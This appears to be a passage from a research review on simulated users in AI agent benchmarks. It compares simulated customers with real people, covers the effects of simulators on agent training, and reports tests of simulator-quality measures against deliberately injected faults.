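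The simulator's mistakes can also count against the agent. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two people with customer service experience labelled every user message in 194 conversations and found only four with an error that could have made the task impossible. That rate may not hold for a harder setting in another benchmark. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), Kantharuban and Mueller sorted failures by whether the agent, the user or the environment caused them. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the customer, the user's share of the failures differed from the share in human conversations by 12 percentage points without a persona, and by 67 with personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*. Designers therefore need to audit each setting separately, which gives human auditors much more to read.

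Simulators also make mistakes that help the agent, so auditing only failed conversations would push scores up. Jain and Sandhu found that the simulated user had broken its instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations. A simulator can also favour one agent over another. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report tests in which three existing sets of quality measures failed to detect this fault.

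EVA-Bench uses a model to check every conversation before scoring and automatically replaces those in which the simulated user went wrong. In a test with four agents, it replaced 12.0% of the conversations. This doesn't distort the scores if the simulator's mistakes are unrelated to the agent, but it can inflate them if the agent causes the mistakes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 conversations, and in 20 of the other 40 it writes such confusing messages that the simulated user loses track of its goal. Discarding those 20 raises the agent's success rate from 60% to 75%.

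Checking each user message before the agent sees it, as *AcCoRD* does, avoids most of this bias because the simulator can correct its mistake and the conversation continues. It also makes every turn slower and more expensive. Designers who discard conversations can report how many they discarded for each agent and calculate the score twice, counting those conversations first as failures and then as successes. If they discarded 12% of an agent's conversations and it succeeded in 60% of the rest, its score would be between 52.8% and 64.8%. A second agent with the same share discarded and a 63% success rate in the rest would score between 55.4% and 67.4%. These ranges overlap, so designers couldn't tell which agent is better.

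## Comparing simulated users with real people

A simulated airline customer can follow its instructions fully and still behave unlike real customers. Jain and Sandhu distinguish between carrying out an assigned role and resembling a person, and they score simulators only on the first. To measure that resemblance, researchers need real people to talk to the same agent about the same tasks.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

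*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people. The researchers recruited them in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Participants read the customer's instructions beside the chat window, talked to an agent built on GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey. The agent also attempted the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customer.

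In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same facts in a full sentence, added that it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent. The person took eight turns and GPT-4o took three, although a failed account lookup caused some of the person's extra turns.

The researchers compare people and simulators on four dimensions, using simple counts of words and patterns:

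- Communication style covers the length of messages, how much the length varies, and polite words.
- Information pattern covers front-loading (the share of the user's words that come in the first two messages) and the number of identifiers, such as order numbers, per message.
- Clarification covers hedging, expressions of certainty, and questions.
- Error reaction covers emotional words, accusations and changes of plan.

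Style and error reaction say something about cooperation, and information pattern about disclosure. No dimension measures how clearly the user states a preference.

For each behaviour, the researchers compare the simulator's average, M, with the human average, H:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A score of 100 means that the averages are equal. People used a polite word in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so the similarity is

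100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) = 47.6.

The same calculation gives the other scores in this table.

| Share of messages with | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| An expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
| A change of plan | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

The formula uses only the ratio of the two averages, so a behaviour that people rarely show counts as much as one they show often. It also doesn't account for differences between customers. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of messages, the simulator would score 100 for politeness, even though real customers vary.

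The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four are scores for the dimensions above. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error in points. Seshadri and colleagues used calibration error to compare an agent's success with people and with simulators. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The table's first row shows how well the groups of participants matched one another.

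| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Success | Survey | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| CoSER-8B | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 89.1 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
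| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest index of the 31 simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest, yet its success score equals the score for people. A simulated customer can evidently produce about the right success rates without talking much like a real customer. Matching success rates are therefore weak evidence that a simulator will work with a different agent, whose success might depend more on the behaviours the simulator gets wrong.

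The researchers also describe simulators as lacking realistic frustration, but their counts support this less well than the differences in length and politeness. In a comparison on 50 tasks, people and the default GPT-5-mini simulator used emotional words equally often, in 1.3% of messages. The counts also cover all messages, not just those that follow an agent's mistake, so they cannot show how either group reacts to mistakes. The transcripts contain suggestive examples, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the pattern rather than sampling at random. For example, when the agent opened the wrong booking, one person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help.

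To close the gap, GPT-5-mini was prompted on the same 50 tasks to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, and front-loading fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated users of a search engine, who wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Several rewritten prompts changed such averages, but a trained classifier could still easily distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

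### Higher and lower success than with people

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, and reached 77.8% with the easiest simulator. The human figure has a standard error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, even though the easiest simulator was selected from 31.

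The Sim2Real researchers conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode" because they give complete information early and remain cooperative. Part of the gap between simulated and real users could instead come from participants who misread their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues attributed most failures with real users to the customer alone. The Sim2Real researchers used a language model to remove poorly played conversations. When they checked it on 51 conversations that one of them had labelled, 34 of the 36 it accepted were good enough. The filter should therefore catch most careless role-play, but a participant who gets one detail of a booking wrong could still pass it and make the agent fail the task.

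Four of the simulators were specialised models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained to act as users or to sound human. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people. This lower success rate does not necessarily correct for the easy mode, because a simulator can lower an agent's score either by being realistically terse or by failing to play the role. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It also gave 4.8 identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sounded certain in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people. An agent that fails with UserLM-8B has therefore not necessarily failed at something a real customer would ask it to do.

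The researchers attribute the low success rates to the models' limited ability to follow complex instructions, citing the models' low indexes. The indexes only partly support this explanation, since CoSER-8B's index of 67.2 is higher than those of several much larger general models. A program that tracks which facts the customer conveyed, like the one Shim and colleagues built, would test the explanation directly. If the specialised models often left out or altered a necessary fact, their low success rates would be weak evidence of how well the agent performs.

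### When customers disagree with the score

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for both scores.

Both the customer's judgment and the program's score can be wrong. Participants could not inspect the final database, so some may have approved a wrong booking. An agent that waives a fee against company policy would also please the customer but score 0. The program accepts only one final state, and later audits found errors in some τ-bench tasks and answer keys. Some disagreements are about what counts as success. When participants reported that policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this, the program gave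 a 1 in 81% of cases, presumably because refusing was correct.

Simulated customers' survey answers are a poor substitute for those of real people. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's human-likeness were 1.11 points higher than participants' on a three-point scale, and its answers also indicated much more willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings of task success, however, were slightly lower. A benchmark that relies on simulated customers' satisfaction ratings would therefore probably overstate how much people like the agent.

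### Personas evolved against human conversations

The Sim2Real researchers based their persona prompt on the differences they had found between people and simulators. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* instead searches for effective prompts automatically, using a method called Persona Policies. A persona policy is a description of how the customer communicates, about 150 to 250 words long, that is added to the simulator's prompt. It does not change the customer's goal, facts or preferences, or the correct outcome.

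The researchers search for a short program that writes personas, rather than for individual personas. Given a task, the program prompts a language model for several contrasting customers, each with a set of traits switched on or off, and then expands each one into instructions. The first version had four traits: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. In each of up to 70 rounds, the new personas talk to an agent and the conversations are scored. A language model then generates comments on the best and worst conversations, and another uses the comments to edit the program. An archive keeps good programs of different kinds so that the search does not settle on one style too soon.

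The score combines two objectives. Human-likeness is a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that a conversation came from a person. The classifier uses only 19 features of the user's messages, similar to the counts in the Sim2Real study. For airline and retail tasks, the human examples are the same 495 conversations.

Human-likeness alone would reward a program that wrote one convincing customer ten times over. The second objective, coverage, therefore checks how well a group of personas spreads over the range of human behaviour. It takes the distance from each human conversation to the nearest simulated one, and from each simulated conversation to the nearest human one. If E is the sum of the two average distances and D is the average distance between two human conversations, then

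coverage = 1 − E / (2D),

with a minimum of 0. Suppose message length were the only feature, and three people averaged 3, 9 and 15 words per message, so that D is 8. Three personas that all averaged 9 words would each match a person exactly, but the people at 3 and 15 words would be 6 away from the nearest persona. E would be 0 + 4, and coverage 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. Personas at 3, 9 and 15 words would score 1, and personas at 50 words or more would score 0.

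On retail tasks, with Qwen3-Next-80B playing the customer, the search raised human-likeness from 0.11 for the default simulator to 0.78, and coverage from 0.05 to 0.60. Held-out human conversations scored 0.95 and 0.61. Asking a model directly for ten personas scored 0.29 for human-likeness and 0.10 for coverage. The search also found difficult behaviour when it started from polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient customers, so the original four traits did not cause it.

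The changes in ordinary counts are easier to picture.

| Behaviour | People | Evolved personas | Default simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 9.2 | 11.4 | 54.6 |
| Words in the opening message | 20 | 13 | 72 |
| Messages with a polite word | 15% | 14% | 50% |
| Messages with an emotional word | 0.8% | 1.2% | 10.0% |

The evolved customers opened with fewer words than people did, so they may withhold slightly too much at the start. The default simulator used far more emotional words than people did, which again suggests that the evidence that it shows too little frustration is weaker than the evidence that it uses too many words.

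The search optimised these features, so good scores on them were expected. The researchers therefore showed conversations to 20 participants, without saying who had played the customer, and kept the answers of the 16 who passed the quality checks. These 16 judged the evolved personas to be human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and the default simulator 46.5%. With 87 conversations, the comparison between personas and people is imprecise, but the personas' lead over the default simulator is unlikely to be due to chance. A similar blind test by Lv and colleagues shows that such near-ties are weak evidence. Raters took their simulated users for human 72% of the time and real users 75%, but there were only 16 transcripts per version, and a simulator with part of its prompt removed was still taken for human 66% of the time.

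A simulated user also has to do more than sound human. Kantharuban and Mueller found that giving these personas to a small model moved the simulated customer's share of the failures much further from the human share.

### Agents trained with the evolved personas

The researchers then tested whether training with these simulated customers helps an agent that later serves real people. They trained two copies of the model Gemma 4 31B on equal amounts of successful conversation, one with only the default simulator and the other with a mixture that included evolved personas. Thirty-six people, who did not know which agent they were talking to, completed 239 chats on 30 retail and airline tasks.

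The agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% of its chats and the other agent in 29.5%. The paper's 23% improvement is relative, since the difference of 6.9 percentage points is 23.4% of 29.5. With 116 and 123 chats, the difference has a standard error of about six points, so the raw rates are compatible with anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 19. Comparing the agents within each task gives a stronger result, with about twice the odds of success for the agent trained on the mixture. Participants also reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of that agent's chats, compared with 18.6% of the other's. These results favour the mixture but don't establish how much it helps.

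The study is weaker evidence of how people disclose information because of its interface. Participants gave information gradually partly because the interface revealed the facts of each task to them piece by piece. It also offered cards that suggested what their character might want or feel next.

### Whether a simulated customer reacts to a bad agent

Benchmarks compare agents, and some of those agents will be worse than any the simulator's designers had in mind. Real customers lose patience with a bad agent. If simulated customers stay patient, they help bad agents more than good ones, which narrows the gap in scores.

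Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) collected the data to test this in *ConvApparel*. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with an AI assistant, in 4,146 conversations. The researchers sent about a fifth of the tasks, without telling participants, to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a degraded search. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one.

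The researchers built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which included an instruction to quit if it became too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples at every turn. The third was fine-tuned on human conversations. In the main test, the second and third had access only to conversations with the good assistant and were then paired with the bad one. If they had learned how shoppers behave, and not just how shoppers sound when all goes well, their behavior should change with the bad assistant as people's had.

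When the test switched from a good assistant to a bad one, two of the simulators showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations. The simulator with only a prompt stayed polite and patient, according to Meshi and Goldman's (2026) blog post about *ConvApparel*. The reverse test, from the bad assistant to the good one, gave a consistent result for the simulator that worked from examples.

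The measure of frustration is weak. Simulators have no feelings to report, so a language model inferred frustration from the text, and it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Its ratings correlated only weakly with participants' own reports (0.17), though human readers did no better. The study also used only one kind of bad assistant. An agent that is polite but slow, or that keeps asking the same question, might expose other faults in the simulators.

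The simulators reacted plausibly but were still easy to recognise. A classifier trained on all three kinds gave their conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human, and a simple comparison of word choices identified 92% of conversations correctly. But a classifier trained only on the prompted simulator classified about 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. The classifier in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* was also trained only on people and the default simulator. The personas' high human-likeness scores may therefore partly reflect their difference from the default simulator, so the blinded ratings are better evidence.

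The fine-tuned simulator reproduces the customers in its data, but Meshi and colleagues did not give it controls for patience or disclosure, which makes it less practical for benchmark designers. They acknowledge that they gave up control for realism, and leave combining the two to future work.

### What an assistant learns from its simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judge a simulator by its effect on an assistant trained with it. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding whole conversations that language-model judges scored highly. Only the simulated user differed between copies. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on the user's side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with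 chatbots.

The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side and choose the better reply at every turn. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Comparison | Share of choices won |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) |
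| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-playing user | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but had no detectable benefit for real people.

Scores with the role-playing user also did not show which assistant was better. The two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 with that user, but 72.9 and 82.5 with the fine-tuned user. People preferred the second assistant. It had been trained with the fine-tuned user, which could have given it an advantage, but another simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations that were new to both assistants, produced almost the same gap. Testing an agent with several different simulators is therefore an easy way to detect whether it has adapted to a single kind of user.

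Making the role-playing user more realistic closed part of the gap with the fine-tuned user. On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the plain role-playing user beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons. Adding real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 68.4%. Using a larger model for the role-playing user did not significantly improve the resulting assistant, but the largest fine-tuned user produced a better assistant than the smaller ones did. Model size seems to help more when the simulator is trained on human behaviour.

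Tool-using agents may benefit less from a fine-tuned simulated user. Its advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths and coding, where there is usually a right answer. A flight booking also has a right answer, though the agent must first get the details from a person. Suh and colleagues name τ-bench as a setting for future work.

### Participants with someone else's problem

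The people in most of these studies were playing a part, so a participant playing the New York traveller would not have to board the night flight. Participants are also paid to finish the task, whereas a real customer can hang up, try another airline or decide not to travel. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticizes earlier studies on these grounds for comparing simulators with role-players, and uses real purchase outcomes instead.

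Role-play probably distorts some settings more than others. Participants are likely to type much as they do in their own lives, so the evidence that simulators write too much and too politely is fairly strong. Anger is harder to act without a real problem such as a lost suitcase, so the 1% of messages with emotional words may be too low for a real complaints desk. Preference clarity is the least tested setting. A participant told "no night flights" already has the preference in plain words, so they can't show how a traveller would hint at it or discover it halfway through. ConvApparel comes closer to real conditions because its participants shopped as if for themselves, as do Suh and colleagues, who let participants choose a topic they knew.

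The studies also share data and tasks. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used the Sim2Real conversations as the human model for its evolved airline and retail personas, so any peculiarities of the Sim2Real participants passed into the personas. Those participants all lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. Both studies, like that of Seshadri and colleagues, rely on customer service tasks from τ-bench or its successor. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* repeated its search on programming and general chatbot conversations, but on programming tasks the personas' information pattern hardly moved towards that of real developers. Its blinded ratings used only retail conversations.

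### A realistic mix or a stress test

Even an airline that knew exactly how its customers behave would have to decide whether to test its agent with a typical mix of them or a mix with an unusually high share of difficult ones. A typical mix gives the success rate that the airline can expect, but it is an inefficient way to learn about rare customers. If 5% are hostile, 200 simulated conversations will include about ten hostile ones, and a success rate of 40% on those ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

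The airline could instead run 100 conversations with hostile customers and 100 with the rest, then weight the results by 5% and 95%. The standard error for hostile customers would fall to about 5 points. If the agent succeeds with 70% of the other customers, the error of the overall rate would rise from 3.3 points to 4.4. The overall estimate would be slightly less precise, but the airline would get a much better view of the failures. A benchmark can therefore over-sample difficult users and still give a realistic estimate, as long as it reports each group separately and someone knows each group's real share of customers.

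Weighting each type of simulated user by its share of real users does not correct for exaggerated behavior within a type. If simulated hostile customers insult the agent in every message and real ones do so only once, counting them as 5% of customers still overstates how much hostility the agent will face, even if that share is right. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* includes simulated users who go off on a tangent in every message, or stay sarcastic to the end after one outburst, and these are probably exaggerated too. Testing with them can show that an agent forgets a booking when distracted, but not how often real customers will cause this.

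Hand-written difficult users are not always harsher than people, however. After training only on default conversations, Gemma succeeded in 65.0% of held-out airline and retail tasks with the default simulator, and in 31.7% with the sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused customers from τ-Trait. In the live study, the agent trained this way succeeded with 29.5% of people. The tasks and the interface differed, so the similar result with difficult customers may be a coincidence, but the default simulator was clearly a poor guide to how this agent would do with people.

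Evolved personas lie between the two approaches. They come from human conversations, which makes caricature less likely, but rewarding coverage favours a group that spans the range of human behaviour, whether or not its proportions are realistic. Ten personas for a task might include one privacy-conscious sceptic whether such people make up 10% of customers or 1%. To forecast results for real customers, an average over the ten has to be weighted by how common each type of customer is.

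Those weights have to come from records of the specific service. Where no records exist, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends a less demanding check, in which researchers rank many agents using simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking holds.

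## Testing the measures of simulator quality

A real user asked an AI agent for a YouTube channel package with a name, logo, banner and description. Zhou and colleagues replayed this request with a simulated user and two other agents. One agent produced the logo and banner as image files, while the other supplied only prompts for making them in a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Its short, casual messages could pass for a person's, but its feedback didn't show that only one agent had done the job.

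The original conversation doesn't show how a simulated user should reply to a different agent, because the real user's replies were responses to the original agent. A measure of simulator quality therefore needs another standard, such as the user's goals, the general habits of real users, or people's ratings of the same agents.

### What the existing measures check

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated users with real ones, using people's ratings. Its data include 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine language models, about half on maths tutoring and half on writing documents. The participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10. A simulated user then worked with the same assistants, and GPT-4o rated those conversations. If the simulator is good, the two sets of ratings should rise and fall together. GPT-4o also judged how closely the simulated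 messages resembled the real user's, and tried to identify the real conversation in pairs of one real and one simulated.

Simulated students given an ordinary prompt wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues then added a profile of each user, with traits such as message length and feedback style. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. However, GPT-4o extracted these profiles from the same conversations that supplied the human ratings. A student described as often pushing back may have done so partly because the tutor was bad, so some of the gain could come from information about how the original conversation went.

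*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) measures realism without using human conversations. A language model checks whether each message is consistent with the simulated user's profile, goal and knowledge. VISTA also measures cost, the variety of the agent's tool calls and the number of distinct agent failures that the conversations expose.

One of their cases shows how a simulated user can stay consistent with its goal and still hide an agent's fault. A shopping agent asked for an order number. One simulated user gave only the number, and the agent wrongly concluded that the order didn't exist. Another had clicked through several account pages to find the number and volunteered other account details too, so the return went through and the test missed the fault. In 100 shopping conversations with each type of simulator, both scored above 99% for consistency with the goal, but the type that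 overshared in this case exposed 69 distinct failures, while the other exposed 79.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt 109 programming tasks from recorded sessions. Their simulator holds the real user's later requests, each with a condition for raising it, and stays silent until a condition is met. A measure called Intent Coverage combines recall, the share of the original requests that the simulator conveyed, with precision, which falls when the simulator strays beyond them:

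coverage = 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × precision.

Coverage was between 0.68 and 0.72 for all seven agents tested, so they seem to have received about the same information. Annotators who compared real and simulated conversations mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Neither result shows that the simulator objects when it should. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested this on 89 recorded sessions by telling the same agent either to repeat actions that the real user had objected to or to avoid them. With a faithful simulated user, the agent told to avoid them should complete more of the work with fewer messages from the user. It won 66.3% of comparisons when the *SWE-WhatIf* simulator played the user, but only 55.6%, which is not reliably better than chance, when the *SWE-Together* simulator did.

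A language model then looked for errors in the replays. In 96.1% of the replays that used the *SWE-Together* simulator, it found at least one point where the simulated user let the agent continue although the real user had stepped in. Kim and colleagues ran every simulator on GPT-5.6 Luna and had a model write some of the prompts, so the original *SWE-Together* simulator may do better. Their own simulator more often made the opposite error, asking for something before the real user had in 33.1% of replays, compared with 12.9% for *SWE-Together*.

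The amount of detail in the opening request can change which agent ranks first. In the same study, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five agents on 26 tasks with a detailed opening request and third on 32 tasks with a brief one. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third on the detailed tasks and first on the brief ones. Each agent attempted each task only once, so part of this reversal may be due to chance.

### Ten deliberate faults

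Zhou and colleagues tested the measures by deliberately damaging a simulator and checking whether its scores fell. They used real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps, games and documents. For each session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted a profile of the user, including their goal, requirements, writing style and conditions for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played the user from this profile.

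Each test compares two replays with the same agent, opening request and files. One replay uses the unmodified simulator (the control), and the other uses the simulator with a single fault added. The conversations can diverge after the opening request, so the fault can affect what the agent does as well as what the simulated user writes.

For a measure that scores single conversations, the researchers subtract the faulty replay's score from the control's and average the differences over all pairs. The measure detects the fault if the whole 95% confidence interval for this average is above zero. For measures that describe groups of users, they draw 200 samples of 100 sessions each and require the 2.5th percentile of the differences to be above zero. A suite, or set of measures, detects a fault if any of its measures does.

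| Fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring one agent | Excuses that agent's errors | No | No | No |
| Complaint as a trait | Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approving broken work | Accepts errors and missing parts | Yes | No | No |
| Stopping early | Leaves after half the real user's turns or fewer | No | No | Yes |
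| Front-loading | States every requirement in two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different goal | Pursues a similar but wrong result | No | Yes | No |
| Forgotten requirements | Loses the profile's list of requirements | No | No | Yes |
| Different style | Writes in a contrasting manner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Debugging | Diagnoses the agent's mistakes for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different language | Switches language after the opening | Yes | Yes | No |

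The three earlier suites detect six, five and six of the faults. The suite that Zhou and colleagues designed detects all ten.

### Rankings, groups and individuals

The new suite scores a simulator at three levels. At the first level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the user's reactions to an agent. Acceptances and finished sessions count for the agent, while corrections and rejections count against it. The researchers rank the agents by these totals and compare this ranking with a reference ranking from another source.

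The second level compares simulated users as a group with real users as a group in what kinds of message they write, how long they go on, whether their criticism follows the agent's errors, and how much of the information comes from them. The third level compares each replay with its original to see whether the user kept the same goal, requirements and character.

The measure of message types shows how a group score works, and how it can mislead. A language model sorts each message after the opening into a type, such as asking for a change, reporting a bug or telling the agent to proceed. If p_sim and p_real are the shares of a type among simulated and real users, the score adds up the overlap:

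S = 100 × Σ min(p_sim, p_real).

The numbers in this example are invented, with only three types of message.

| Users | Change | Bug report | Proceed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50% | 20% | 30% | 100 |
| Unmodified simulator | 50% | 35% | 15% | 50 + 20 + 15 = 85 |
| All approve broken work | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40 + 0 + 30 = 70 |
| Half approve broken work | 45% | 17.5% | 37.5% | 45 + 17.5 + 30 = 92.5 |

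The unmodified simulator complains more than real people do, so mixing in some users who never complain improves the average, but it makes half of the conversations useless for finding faults. The experiment had a similar result. The control had a higher message-type score in every draw when all simulated users approved broken work, but in only 14% to 23% of comparisons when 10% to 50% of them did.

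### Faults of cooperation and disclosure

A user who approves broken work is an extreme case of the agreeable customer. SimulatorArena is credited with detecting this fault because its writing-style rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, but its rating of the interaction with the agent rose by about one point out of ten. When Zhou and colleagues combined each earlier suite's measures into a single score, all three scores tended to be higher for the users who approved everything.

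Part of the reason may be that some of these measures were never meant for simulators. Wu and colleagues count the user's corrections to judge agents, on the assumption that a better agent needs fewer. Judging a simulator by the same count, with fewer corrections treated as better, favors a user who never complains. This can't explain VISTA's result. Its score rose on consistency alone, perhaps because a user who agrees to everything has few chances to contradict the profile.

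Stopping early can raise a fidelity score because the unmodified simulator goes on longer than real users do. If a real user writes 10 messages and the simulator writes 25, stopping the simulator after 5 reduces the error in length from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 2, even though the simulator may leave before checking the work. In the experiment, stopping early also brought the mix of messages closer to that of real users and raised the message-type score by 18 points. None of the new suite's group measures detected the fault. Its requirements check did, but the control scored higher in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. Intent Coverage detects early stopping much better, because a simulated user who leaves early doesn't make some of the original requests.

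Unmodified simulated users also front-load information. In one real session, a person building a voice assistant chose a Colombian voice, had problems with it, and later asked for a Mexican voice that spoke faster. The simulated user asked for a fast Mexican voice straight away. It started with a preference that the real person had formed through trial and error, so the agent no longer had to handle a change of mind.

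All four suites detect front-loading when every user does it, but it is harder to detect when fewer users do. With the best of the new group measures, the control group outscored the faulty one in 96% of comparisons when every user front-loaded, but in only 56% when one in ten did. A benchmark's fidelity score could therefore miss a fair number of such users.

### Bias for or against an agent

Favouring one agent, the only fault that all three earlier suites miss, is also one of the most damaging, because a simulator can be polite, consistent and complete while giving one agent an easier time. The new suite detects it through the agreement between rankings, which it measures with Kendall's τ. If C is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then

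τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Favouritism lowered τ by 0.04, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.08. The corresponding measure in SimulatorArena fell by 0.03, but its interval reached zero, so it counts as a miss. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes τ by 2/36, or about 0.06. Both average effects are smaller than that, and the difference between the detection and the miss is slight. The new measure does better at telling biased groups of replays from unbiased ones. When all of the favoured agent's replays were biased, it scored the unbiased group higher in 99% of comparisons, compared with 64% for the best earlier suite and 58% for the Sim2Real index.

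Turning a past complaint into a permanent trait has the opposite effect. If a person was annoyed because the original agent kept failing, the extracted profile may describe them as someone who distrusts agents. The simulated user then keeps demanding corrections after a new agent has done everything right. All the suites detect this, most clearly in the number of corrections, which rose by about seven per conversation.

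Profiles can also record the original agent's choices as the user's requirements. One user asked for accurate speech models that run on an ordinary processor, and the original agent picked two products. The extracted profile listed both as requirements. A new agent that chose an equally good product could then face objections the real user would never have made. The intent model in *SWE-WhatIf* reduces this risk by tying each request to the situation that prompted it, and by having a second model check for requirements that are too specific.

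### Six simulators, three winners

Zhou and colleagues then applied their suite to six simulators on 351 real sessions. Three of the six, the profile-based ones, are their own. Each level has a score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the three level scores.

| Simulator | Agent ranking | Group | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
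| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS, 9 billion parameters | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led at all three levels. The SimulatorArena simulator's ranking of the agents was closest to the reference, with a τ of 0.67, meaning it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order. The Sonnet 5 simulator had a τ of 0.44, or 26 pairs. The difference of four pairs is small. The simulators also differ in both their prompts and their underlying models, so the table can't separate the effects of the two.

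Simulators that resembled real users as a group did not always rank agents well. MIMESIS and the τ²-Bench simulator share the second-highest score for group resemblance but have the two lowest scores for ranking agents. Suh and colleagues, who judged simulators by the assistants trained with them, note that many measures of fidelity seem plausible but it isn't obvious beforehand which ones predict usefulness.

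### How much ten out of ten means

The same researchers built the winning suite and chose the faults. They drew most of the faults from earlier studies and from problems in their own replays, which makes the list less arbitrary, but several faults match a measure almost exactly. For example, one fault removes the user's requirements, and one measure checks whether the user kept them. A fairer test would use faults chosen by people who had no part in designing any of the suites.

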